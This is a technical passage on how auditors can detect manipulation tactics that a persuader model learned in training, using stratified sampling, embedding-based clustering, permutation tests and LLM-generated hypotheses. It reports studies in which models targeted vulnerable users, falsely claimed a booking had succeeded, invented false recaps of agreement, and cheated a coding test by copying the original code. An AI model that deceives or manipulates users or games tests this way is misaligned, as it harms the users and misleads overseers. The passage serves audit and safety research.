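The auditor next has to decide what counts as one example. Dividing messages into sentences separates the moves within a message and provides the most examples. But a sentence such as "So you'd like to start in June" is an accurate recap only if the listener has just said so, and the auditor can't tell that from the sentence alone, or even from the full turn without its context.

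Jiang and colleagues tested how much the context matters. Where a customer had disclosed a vulnerability, they replaced that sentence with its opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now") and had two judge models relabel the unchanged reply. The label changed for 4,226 replies. On these, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time. On their ordinary test replies, adding the message raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 83.0%, so wording alone is often enough, though it would not be for the false recap.

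Even a pair of turns can be too short, because the listener may have agreed three turns earlier. A workable compromise is to count persuader turns but store each one with the listener's previous message and the whole dialogue so far. An auditor who later clusters the turns by similarity can then use this context to check what a cluster contains.

Some tactics are patterns in the order of moves. Liu and colleagues' trained persuader asked an open question about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its first turns. It asked far fewer as the conversation went on, while practical plans and requests for commitment peaked in the middle. An auditor who labeled every move correctly but only counted the labels would miss this pattern, because the totals would be the same if the persuader had asked its questions last. To preserve the order, the auditor can record each turn's position and write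 each dialogue as a sequence, such as question, question, plan, request.

This is a good example of a tactic that spans a conversation, but weak evidence that training produced a new one. Liu and colleagues write that the pattern arose "without any explicit instruction about conversational phasing". But the prompt they gave every persuader includes the advice "Diagnose first", and the judge that scored strategy rewarded open questions before arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same prompt but not trained in their setup, showed a similar sequence. The starting model also asked fewer questions as the conversation went on, though it offered far fewer concrete plans. Training probably strengthened a sequence the prompt had already suggested. An auditor should read the prompt and the reward rules before describing any pattern as spontaneous.

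The auditor needs to examine both whole dialogues and single turns, because they tend to reveal different behavior. When Yan and colleagues had a language model summarize entire Diplomacy games, the summaries described broad strategies such as alliances against Germany. They largely missed smaller habits that appeared in an analysis of the player's own turns, including ultimatums and a tendency to speak as Napoleon.

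Each belief measurement should also stay attached to its turn. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) covers 255 four-turn conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people who reported their beliefs along the way. Those beliefs took varied paths that ratings taken only before and after the conversation would have missed. In one simulated conversation that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, two of the five turns account for 95.9% of the total belief movement. Crediting all five turns equally would make the other three look far more persuasive than they were.

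Whatever the unit, the auditor should count only the persuader's words, as Yan and colleagues did when they excluded game updates and tool responses. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake listeners agreeing more often for a change in the persuader's style. The auditor should also check the speaker labels. In a sample dialogue from Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, the persuader asks how much the simulated donor would like to give, and the donor replies as though it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today".

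### Persuaders that single out vulnerable listeners

A persuader may treat different listeners differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by another model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. They counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, then repeated the cycle.

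In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or theft. Some were vulnerable, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity no longer differed from the starting model's.

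The users' profiles made this fairly easy, because they described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users vulnerable. When the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to target users with the right color, and did so faster than before. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out from the conversation who was vulnerable, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

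In one case, the study also found that blocking one tactic led to another. In a ticket-booking setting, the booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. This is another reason to compare persuaders trained with and without a filter or penalty.

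The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training can find vulnerable users if they exist, but can't show how common such users are, because the researchers built theirs to reward harm. This is a practical concern because, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback.

Later research has moved towards human participants and newer models. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, 10,101 people took part, and how often a model tried to manipulate them did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. An auditor therefore can't infer how effective a model's manipulation is from how often it tries, or how often it tries from how effective it is.

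Jiang and colleagues looked directly at targeting, with 15 models and 619,600 replies. Each customer message disclosed either a vulnerability or, in a matched version, its opposite. This let them subtract any change that had nothing to do with vulnerability:

targeting = (rise for vulnerable customers) − (rise for matched customers)

Here, the rise is the increase in exploitative replies when the assistant has a hidden goal. Among the nine open-source models, targeting was 6.7 percentage points for customers in distress and 10.4 for those short of money. It was −3.4 for customers who knew little about the subject, so an average over all customers would have obscured part of the pattern. An auditor can apply the same formula to training by measuring the rise from the starting model to the trained persuader instead.

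The assistants also used different tactics for different vulnerabilities. They mostly offered distressed customers emotional relief and told those short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. With customers who had nobody to talk to, they most often offered themselves as someone to rely on. Detectors trained without one of the four situations scored 73.0 on it, while detectors trained on the same number of replies from all four scored 84.0. A search that leaves out a type of listener may likewise miss a tactic used only on that type. However, these assistants got their goals from a prompt and answered only one message each, so the evidence that training produces targeting still comes mainly from simulations.

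The remedy is to stratify the transcripts, which means grouping them by listener type and comparing the models within each group. Suppose the starting model uses the false recap in 1% of dialogues with everyone. The trained persuader still uses it in 1% of most dialogues but in 40% of those with vulnerable listeners, who are 2% of the total. Its overall rate is:

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.78%

The overall rise is less than one percentage point, but among vulnerable listeners it is 39 points. Stratifying matters most for persuaders that have practised on varied listeners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that training persuaders against a mix of listener types produced larger belief changes than training them only against listeners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Its case studies suggest that the persuaders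 learned to adapt their presentation.

Grouping dialogues by psychological type is a sensible start, but the favorite-color result means that the auditor should also group them by ordinary details in the scenario, such as age or occupation. When the persuader has to infer the type from the conversation, the auditor should group by the listener's hidden profile, because grouping by the persuader's apparent guess would mix up the types wherever the guess is wrong.

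### How many dialogues to collect

If 2% of listeners are vulnerable and the auditor draws listeners at random, the chance that *n* dialogues include none of them is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The auditor therefore needs 149 dialogues, each with a different listener. The persuader might not use the tactic on every vulnerable listener, though. If it does so with three-quarters of them, the relevant share falls to 1.5% and the auditor needs 199 dialogues.

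One example is rarely enough to recognize a pattern. If 2% of dialogues have a vulnerable listener, a sample of 1,500 will contain 30 such listeners on average (30 / 0.02 = 1,500), but almost half of samples that size will contain fewer. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 30, the auditor needs nearly 2,000 dialogues.

The fundraising experiment has 2,000 dialogues per model but only 500 different listeners, about ten of whom would be vulnerable. Those ten take part in 40 dialogues per model, and dialogues with the same listener resemble each other. A standard correction divides the number of dialogues by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of dialogues per listener and ρ is the correlation between those dialogues. With four dialogues per listener and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 dialogues provide only as much information as 16 independent ones.

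When the listeners are simulated, the auditor can write 50 of the 500 scenarios for vulnerable listeners, which gives 200 dialogues per model. This requires fewer dialogues than collecting more at random, but the auditor then has to weight the results to estimate an overall rate. Without the weights, the persuader in the example above would seem to use the false recap in 4.9% of dialogues instead of 1.78%. This approach works only for vulnerabilities the auditor has thought of, so some scenarios should still come from a random draw.

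The scenarios also need to resemble those used in training. Williams and colleagues suggest that standard tests missed the harmful behavior because they didn't include the situations that trigger it. Liu and colleagues' test scenarios were new to the persuader, but 95% had high stakes, compared with 48% in training. Transcripts from such a test could lack a tactic that the persuader uses only for everyday requests.

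### Dividing the scenarios

Before reading any dialogues, the auditor splits the 500 scenarios at random into a discovery half and a confirmation half. Each half has 250 scenarios, with 1,000 dialogues and 5,000 persuader turns per model. The auditor searches only the discovery half for tactics and leaves the confirmation half unread until there are candidates to test.

All the dialogues from a scenario, by both models, have to go into the same half. Suppose one listener has a daughter who relies on school meals, and the persuader mentions her in all four dialogues. If two of those dialogues fell into each half, "mentions the listener's daughter" would turn up in the discovery half, and the other half would seem to confirm it. Jiang and colleagues likewise tested their detectors only on scenarios absent from the training data.

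Scenarios that share a template should also stay in the same half, because changing a listener's name doesn't make a new situation. The auditor should split the scenarios randomly within each listener type. Otherwise, a rare type could end up almost entirely in one half, and the auditor would either miss the tactic used on it or have almost nothing left to test that tactic on.

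## Clustering what the persuader says

The discovery half of the fundraising experiment contains 5,000 turns from the starting model and 5,000 from the trained persuader. Clustering groups these turns by similarity, without using a list of tactics. The auditor can then read a sample from each group instead of all 10,000 turns, and check which groups contain more turns from the trained persuader than from the starting model.

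The procedure has seven steps:

1. Embed every turn. An embedding model converts a text into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Remove the topic, so that turns about school meals don't form a group simply because they mention school meals.
3. Reduce each list to fewer numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands.
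4. Group the turns with a clustering algorithm, without telling it which model wrote which turn.
5. Read about 30 turns from each cluster, some typical and some chosen at random.
6. Describe in a sentence what the speaker does in them.
7. Count each model's turns in the cluster and test whether the trained persuader has more than chance would explain.

Suppose one cluster contains 180 turns in which the speaker sums up an agreement that the listener hasn't made. The trained persuader produced 150 of them (3.0% of its turns) and the starting model produced 30 (0.6%). The rest of the procedure determines whether the auditor sees such a cluster.

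Both models' turns have to go through the same embedding model. An auditor could use the persuader's own internal activity instead, but training changes that activity, so the same sentence might get a different embedding before and after training. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which tracks a model's problem-solving strategies during reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by computing every embedding with a copy of the model frozen before training.

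### Why clusters follow the subject

Embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, and much of a text's meaning is its subject. But a text's embedding also reflects its source. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, clustered tweets by US senators together with summaries of congressional bills. Some clusters were mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries, although both sources covered subjects such as immigration. This may be partly because developers often train embedding models on batches of text from a single source, which can leave texts from different sources far apart.

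In the fundraising experiment, each scenario has its own details, such as a daughter who relies on school meals. Raw embeddings would tend to group the turns that mention her, whatever the speaker is doing in them. The usual sign of this problem is a cluster whose turns come from very few scenarios. The discovery half has 40 turns per scenario, so 180 turns about one subject could all come from five of the 250 scenarios, whereas 180 turns scattered at random would come from about 128. A tactic aimed at one type of listener would also appear in only a few scenarios, but then the trained persuader should supply most of the cluster's turns.

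Tactics are easier to see when every conversation has the same subject. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) measured the similarity of utterances in charity-donation dialogues labelled with 50 strategies. Utterances with the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.632, while the averages of different strategies had a similarity of 0.559. The strategies are probably further apart than this small gap suggests, because averages tend to resemble each other more than single utterances do.

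### Subtracting the scenario's average

The simplest way to remove the topic is to average the embeddings of all 40 turns from a scenario and subtract the result from each turn:

adjusted embedding = turn's embedding − scenario's average embedding

The remainder shows how a turn differs from others in the same scenario. The average has to include turns from both models, because subtracting each model's own average would remove anything the trained persuader did in every turn, along with the topic.

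Subtracting even a shared average removes part of a tactic's effect on the embeddings. Suppose the tactic shifts a turn's embedding by *t* and appears in a share *p* of the scenario's turns. The average then includes *pt*, so subtracting it leaves a shift of (1 − *p*)*t* in the turns with the tactic. A tactic used in one turn out of 40 loses 2.5% of its shift, but one that the trained persuader uses in all 20 of its turns loses half. If use varies between scenarios, the remaining shift also varies, and the algorithm may fail to group turns that use the same tactic.

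Subtracting a topic's average could easily remove some of the persuasion along with the topic, because people and models persuade differently on different subjects. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) labeled 7,657 turns that language models wrote in everyday conversations with Zeng's 40 techniques. The mix of techniques differed strongly between topics but was similar across 15 types of user response.

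Fan and colleagues used a more refined method, linear erasure, which changes the embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can tell which source a text came from. They clustered newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders, then compared the clusters with 21 policy areas. They measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. Erasure raised purity for all ten embedding models, from a range of 0.21 to 0.33 before to a range of 0.30 to 0.48 after. Even in the best result, more than half of the texts fell outside their cluster's most common policy area.

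Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can also distort the content a researcher wants to keep, if that content is correlated with the source. Erasure is better suited to three sources than to 250 scenarios, because erasing 250 labels can remove up to 249 independent directions from an embedding that may have only 768. Subtracting each scenario's average is the better choice here because it preserves the differences within each scenario.

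Neither method deals with writing style, for which the auditor has no labels. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) compared three ways to remove dominant patterns from embeddings without labels, using six text collections and ten embedding models. In the main evaluation, all three made the embeddings more useful on average. But the unwanted information often remained, and nonlinear methods could recover it even when linear tests barely could. Removing dominant patterns is also risky in an audit, because the dominant pattern may be the change that training produced.

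Clusters can also reflect where a turn falls in the dialogue. The persuader trained by Liu and colleagues usually opened with a question, so a cluster of its questions would mostly pick out opening turns. The model they started from relied more on generic remarks that left the decision to the listener. To find such a difference, the auditor has to compare the two models' turns at the same position.

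### Embedding a description instead

Another option is to have a language model describe what the speaker does, without mentioning the topic, and to embed that description. "So we've settled on $10 a month for school meals, starting in June" might become "states specific terms as agreed when the listener has shown only general interest". A model that reads the dialogue so far can describe an honest recap and a false one differently even when their wording is the same. Subtraction can't separate the two, because identical wording produces identical embeddings.

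Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, tested this approach on AI agents that write software. A language model summarizes each action without details of the particular project, so that two searches for a function in different projects come out alike. Their tool embeds the summaries, arranges them on a two-dimensional map and highlights the areas where one group of agents is denser than the others. For each group, the highlighting shows:

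difference at a point = group's density − average density of the other groups

They measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case of cheating on three coding tests. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Clusters from HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
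| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, the method without summaries did no better than reading at random. Using cheaper models for summarizing and embedding made the results only slightly worse, with averages of 2, 2 and 4.

A serious drawback of using descriptions to find unlisted tactics is that they can reintroduce the familiar names. A model that has read a great deal about persuasion may describe the false recap as "seeks commitment". The embedding of that phrase will lie among ordinary requests for commitment, so the auditor will have unintentionally returned to closed-set labelling. A labeller almost always finds a familiar name that seems to fit. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, all but three of the 7,657 turns received at least one of Zeng's techniques.

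The auditor can tell the describing model to avoid the names of techniques, then search the descriptions for terms from the taxonomy to check whether it did. Zhong and colleagues adjusted their instructions using pairs of actions, none involving cheating, that should get similar descriptions. An auditor should also include pairs that should get different descriptions, such as an honest recap and a false one. Otherwise, the instructions may lead the model to leave out the detail that makes a tactic new.

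It makes sense to run both methods, because subtracting averages preserves the speaker's wording and doesn't depend on another model's vocabulary, while descriptions can take context into account. A cluster that appears only in the adjusted embeddings often reflects style, but it may also be a tactic that the descriptions reduced to a textbook term, so it is still worth reading.

### What the algorithms do with rare tactics

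The most common algorithm, k-means, needs the number of clusters in advance. It picks that many starting centres, assigns each turn to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its turns, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means puts every turn in a cluster, but it can leave a rare tactic inside a larger cluster.

The reason is that k-means tries to minimize the total squared distance between turns and their centres. Separating two groups of sizes *a* and *b*, whose centres are a distance *d* apart, reduces that total by:

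*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *d*²

K-means tries to minimize the total squared distance between each turn and the center of its cluster. Separating the 180 recaps from 1,000 ordinary requests whose center is a distance *d* away reduces this total by 153*d*². Splitting the 1,000 requests into two equal halves whose centers are also *d* apart reduces it by 250*d*². With few clusters, k-means therefore tends to divide a common behavior before it isolates a rare one. Using 100 clusters, with an average of 100 turns each, makes it more likely that the recaps will get their own cluster. They may then be split across two or three clusters, but the auditor can merge those after reading them.

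HDBSCAN looks for dense areas of turns separated by sparser ones. It gradually raises the density required for turns to count as connected, and keeps the groups that stay connected longest. The user sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters, and the algorithm labels any turn outside these clusters as noise. A minimum of 200 would discard all 180 recaps, much as Freeborn and colleagues' ten-instance rule discarded rare strategies. A lower minimum might not help if the persuader phrases the tactic in so many ways that the turns never form a dense area.

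An auditor who uses HDBSCAN should therefore count how much of the noise comes from each model. If noticeably more than half comes from the trained persuader, the noise may contain something that training added, and the auditor should read a sample of it or cluster it again.

The evidence on which algorithm is better is mixed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe *Clio*, a tool Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models. They chose k-means partly because the conversations formed a continuum with few clear gaps. In the coding tests by Zhong and colleagues, HDBSCAN beat random reading on two tests but did much worse on SWE-bench, where only 2.0% of the actions were the kind they were looking for. That is close to the 1.8% of turns in the recap cluster.

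In *GLEAN*, Zou, Singh and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference between three clustering methods. On a set of bank customers' questions, k-means sorted 75.9% correctly, HDBSCAN 75.4% and a third method 75.0%. But they had already retrained the embedding model to separate the categories, and even the rarest third of the categories had between 32 and 104 training examples each. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would find a rare tactic in ordinary embeddings.

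A rare tactic can disappear before clustering starts. Principal component analysis, a standard way to shorten embeddings, keeps the directions in which the turns vary most. A shift that affects half of all turns adds 14 times as much variance as a shift of the same size that affects 1.8%, so the rarer one is more likely to be lost. Zhong and colleagues used t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together on a map. The map is useful for browsing, but the distances between its groups mean little.

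Some tools also remove small clusters to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an analysis of Clio's privacy protections, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. An auditor with simulated listeners has no real users to protect, and Tamkin and colleagues themselves drop the minimum size when they investigate misuse.

K-means and HDBSCAN put each turn in at most one cluster, but a single turn can both flatter the listener and misstate an agreement. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by representing a text as a mixture of features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) merges these features into topics.

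### Testing whether training made the difference

The recap cluster contains 3.0% of the trained persuader's turns and 0.6% of the starting model's, or 1.8% of all turns. If training had made no difference and all turns were independent, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.018 × 0.982 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) = 0.00266

The gap is 0.024, so *z* = 0.024 / 0.00266 ≈ 9.0. The gap is nine times its standard error.

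Turns from the same scenario aren't independent, however, so the test needs the same correction as dialogues with the same listener. With 20 turns per model in each scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error grows by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 2.9, and *z* falls to 5.3. This is still strong evidence, but the correction would change the conclusion for a weaker effect. If training had only doubled the recaps from 30 to 60, *z* would be 3.2 before the correction and 1.9 after it.

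The auditor can avoid having to assume a correlation of 0.1 by shuffling the model labels. For each scenario, a program randomly swaps the two models' labels or leaves them alone. It then recounts the cluster. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often a gap of 120 turns would arise if the labels made no difference. The labels within a scenario are swapped or left alone together, so the shuffling preserves any correlation between its turns.

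The auditor must also allow for the number of clusters, because testing 100 of them at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms. Testing each at the 0.05% level keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. That level corresponds to a *z* of about 3.5, which the recap cluster exceeds. Trying many settings and keeping the most lopsided cluster would make the result look stronger than it is, so a clean test has to use the confirmation half.

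A high *z* doesn't show that a cluster is a tactic. If the trained persuader thanked people more warmly, a cluster of thanks would also have a high *z*. Zhong and colleagues give a similar caution about their density map, which they intend as a guide to what people should read, not as a statistical test.

### Changing the seed or the embedding model

K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, and t-SNE usually has a random element too, so another run can give different clusters. The auditor should repeat the clustering with perhaps ten random seeds and look for the cluster each time. If a second run has a cluster of 200 turns that includes 160 of the original 180, the two clusters share 160 of their 220 distinct turns, an overlap of 73%. If the overlap is usually 20%, the cluster is probably an accident of one run.

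Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of stability. In three runs by Zou and colleagues, accuracy on the bank questions varied by a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. But an algorithm that lost the recap tactic completely would misplace only 1.8% of turns. The results for rare behavior in the coding tests were much less steady. With HDBSCAN, the number of actions a reviewer had to read on ImpossibleBench averaged 20, with a standard deviation of 24. (These runs also used a different random half of the data each time, so the seed was not the only cause.)

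The choice of embedding model can matter more than whether the topic is erased. In Fan and colleagues' test with three sources, the best model without erasure had a purity of 0.33, while the worst model with erasure reached only 0.30. Larger models were not reliably better, since one of the small models had the highest purity after erasure. An auditor should try at least two embedding models from different developers and treat a cluster that appears with only one of them as weak evidence.

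### How well clustering finds categories

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they generated in 15 languages from 20 known topics. Clio summarized each conversation, clustered the summaries, and assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It placed 94% of conversations under the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set with 18 harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly.

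These figures come from a fairly easy test. Clio received the list of topics before the final step, so the test shows that its small clusters rarely mixed topics, but not that it could have found the 20 topics on its own. When it built the higher categories on its own, most were sensible, but it put a large share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

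Even good clusters can have unhelpful titles. Tamkin and colleagues checked 183 clusters by hand and judged 99% of the titles accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for flagged ones. The most common fault among the flagged conversations was a title too generic about the type of harm. The title "asks the listener to commit to a donation" would probably pass the same check for the recap cluster, and an auditor who read only titles would not look further. Keeping a few full quotations next to each title makes this mistake less likely.

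Clustering can still find patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together.

Research on discovering new categories is closer to the auditor's problem, because the researcher supplies labelled examples of some categories and the method has to find the rest. The usual approach is to embed the texts and run k-means. Zou and colleagues improved on this by having a language model judge ambiguous cases and retraining the embedding model on its answers. They measured accuracy as the share of texts sorted correctly when a program matches clusters to true categories in the way that maximizes that share. On a set of bank questions with a quarter of the categories known, accuracy rose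 during training from 47.5% to 74.6% on the new categories and from 67.5% to 80.9% on the known ones.

The size of the starting list made a large difference on the bank questions, where overall accuracy was 77.0% with a quarter of the categories known but 30.9% with only 5% known. On a set of requests from several domains, accuracy was still 88.2% with 5% known. An auditor with Zeng's 40 techniques has many known categories, but nobody knows what share of the trained persuader's tactics they represent. Zou and colleagues also gave their method the total number of categories, which an auditor doesn't know either.

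*NILC* (Wang, Yang and Lin, 2025) argues that the usual approach can't use the embedding and the clustering to correct each other. In its method, a language model summarizes each cluster from about ten examples, and the summary serves as a second centre for the cluster. The model also rewrites short or ambiguous texts before the method clusters them again. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on six datasets. In an audit, though, the rewriting could hide the tactics being looked for. The false "I agree" of the 2017 negotiation agents was short and ambiguous, and a rewrite would probably have turned it into an ordinary counter-offer.

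These benchmarks are mostly short questions on different subjects, such as a lost card or an exchange rate, which embeddings separate well. Results are worse on longer texts about what people did to each other. In *Generalized Category Discovery in Event-Centric Contexts*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on Chinese scam reports, where online-shopping scams were 100 times as common as the rarest type. The method correctly sorted 60.0% of reports of known types and 44.1% of reports of new types. The 44.1% depended on tuning the weight given to reports the method had reclassified. With the initial weight, accuracy on new types was 33.2%, below the 36.2% of an older method.

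Low accuracy here doesn't always mean bad clusters. Luo and colleagues note that clustering may group reports with the same sequence of events, such as a scammer who takes payment and vanishes, while people sort them by the service on offer, such as a loan or a driving licence. Someone looking for tactics would often prefer the grouping by events. A more serious problem is that reports of rare types can end up in the clusters of common ones.

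The best evidence that clustering can find something nobody was looking for comes from Zhong and colleagues. They mapped agents' actions on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code, and found a group of actions concentrated in one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The model was copying the original code from the project's history, which the test's designers had left accessible. After the maintainers fixed this, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The researchers found the problem with less than ten minutes of reading. When they used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a similar action from SWE-bench, it labeled the action routine until they gave it the report of the problem.

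Cheating of this kind is easier to confirm than an influence tactic, because we can check whether the code came from the history. But Zhong and colleagues also found that adding descriptions of the behavior in their clusters to the instructions of weaker judge models helped them recognize it, raising their AUROC on ImpossibleBench by up to 6.5 points. A description of the false recap might help a labelling model in the same way.

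## Asking a language model what differs between two sets of transcripts

Clustering groups the turns first, and the auditor then works out what each group has in common. The auditor can instead start with a language model's guesses about how two sets of transcripts differ, then use a program to count how often each guess holds.

One model, the proposer, reads a small sample from each set and writes hypotheses, such as "sums up the talk as if the listener had agreed". Another model, the validator, reads texts that the proposer has not seen and decides whether each hypothesis fits each text. The score of a hypothesis is:

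score = share of trained-persuader texts that fit − share of starting-model texts that fit

A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 means the hypothesis fits every text from the trained persuader and none from the starting model. One turn can fit several hypotheses, whereas k-means puts it in a single cluster. A hypothesis can also refer to what the listener said earlier, as long as each text comes with the preceding dialogue.

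### From GPT-3 to stated goals

Zhong, Snell and colleagues built an early version of this method with GPT-3 in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). The model could read only about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so they showed it five texts from each set and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0". Repeating this with different samples produced 60 hypotheses. The validator then compared 400 random pairs of texts, and the system kept the five hypotheses that best distinguished the two sets.

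They tested it on 54 pairs of text collections whose difference people had already described. It succeeded on a pair if at least one of its five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one. GPT-3 alone succeeded on four pairs. Adding the validator raised this to 17, training the proposer on practice hypotheses raised it to 33, and a larger trained proposer reached 41, or 76%. Since the validator only checks hypotheses, the rise from four to 17 means the untrained proposer was already writing some good ones among many bad ones.

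The system also found that a dataset often used to test whether models recognize subjective writing actually contrasts movie reviews with plot summaries, a fact many researchers had missed.

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They split every collection in half, used one half to generate hypotheses, and had human raters test them on the other. Their 675 comparisons include successful versus failed negotiations on Craigslist, and lies versus honest statements from the game Diplomacy.

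To measure accuracy, they made 300 artificial problems, each with two differences. One set might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, for instance, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal is to compare topics, the language is a distraction. With the validator, the system answered with its highest-scoring hypothesis. Without the validator, it picked a hypothesis at random. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the answer matched the right difference this often:

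| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With the validator | 27% | 15% |
| Without the validator | 8% | 5% |

A current model would probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023, and the grading in the right-hand column is a bit strict, since "is in English" is also a fair answer when the model isn't given the goal. But the test resembles the auditor's problem, because a trained persuader's longer and more fluent messages can distract a proposer just as the French text did.

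The validator's scores were also too high. The system reported 3,296 differences, and Zhong, Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to check 21 of them, chosen partly because they looked likely to hold up. Of those, 13 held up. For the five differences the paper describes in detail, the model's scores averaged 0.25 and the human scores 0.11. For example, the model gave a score of 0.38 to the claim that reviews of a budget airline more often mention a lack of legroom, while people gave it 0.16. The two sets of scores ranked the differences similarly, with a correlation of 0.71. An auditor can therefore use a validator's scores to decide what to read first, but shouldn't quote them as effect sizes without a human check.

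### Hypotheses about the fundraising persuader

In the fundraising experiment, the auditor divides up the discovery half. The proposer reads turns from 50 of its 250 scenarios, which is 1,000 turns per model. The validator scores the hypotheses on the other 200 scenarios, with 4,000 turns per model. Suppose the proposer writes 60 hypotheses, including these five:

| Hypothesis | Trained persuader | Starting model | Score | *z* |
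|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes more than three sentences | 61.0% | 38.0% | +0.230 | 12.1 |
| Suggests giving every month | 22.0% | 9.0% | +0.130 | 9.4 |
| Sums up the talk as if the listener had agreed | 3.0% | 0.6% | +0.024 | 4.7 |
| Seeks commitment | 18.0% | 16.0% | +0.020 | 1.4 |
| Mentions the listener's daughter | 0.4% | 0.5% | −0.001 | −0.4 |

The *z* values are corrected for turns that come from the same scenario, as in the test of the recap cluster. With 60 hypotheses, *z* has to exceed about 3.3 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

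The auditor rejects the last two hypotheses. The one about the daughter came from a single scenario that happened to be in the proposer's sample. "Seeks commitment" covers the false recaps, but also so many ordinary requests that it hides the increase in false recaps. The first two hypotheses are true but don't describe a new tactic, since one is about length and the other is about what the persuader asks for. The recap is the only remaining candidate.

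An auditor who read only the highest-scoring hypotheses might miss the recap, because the score is higher for differences that affect many turns. If the auditor instead sorts the hypotheses that pass the significance test by the ratio of the two shares, the recap comes first (5.0), ahead of monthly giving (2.4) and length (1.6). The test has to come before the sorting because ratios are unreliable for very rare behavior.

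These figures assume a perfect validator. If the validator makes errors at the same rate in both sets, then:

measured score = true score × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If the validator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the recap's score falls only from 0.024 to 0.019. But the validator then flags 4.3% of the trained persuader's turns, and almost half of those aren't false recaps, which will confuse anyone who reads them.

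Unequal error rates are more dangerous. Suppose neither model uses the tactic, but the validator tends to flag confident wording as a claim that the listener has agreed. If it wrongly flags 4.4% of turns from the more confident trained persuader and 2.0% from the starting model, the score is again 0.024, and the auditor would report a tactic that neither model uses.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

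*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' answers to the same prompt, which removes differences in subject. GPT-4o reads five pairs of answers at a time and proposes scales on which the answers differ, for example from formal to friendly. Two judges from different model families, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then decide which answer in each new pair is further along each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops scales on which the judges barely agree or the two models barely differ.

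It then tries to guess which model wrote which answer from the remaining scales. It sends the pairs it gets wrong back to GPT-4o and asks for differences that the current scales don't cover. On a large collection of chatbot conversations, the scales drawn from the data identified the model 68.7% of the time after the first round, compared with 72.1% for ten scales that GPT-4o had listed in advance. After three rounds, the figure rose to 80.3%. Both sets of scales predicted which answer users preferred about 60% of the time.

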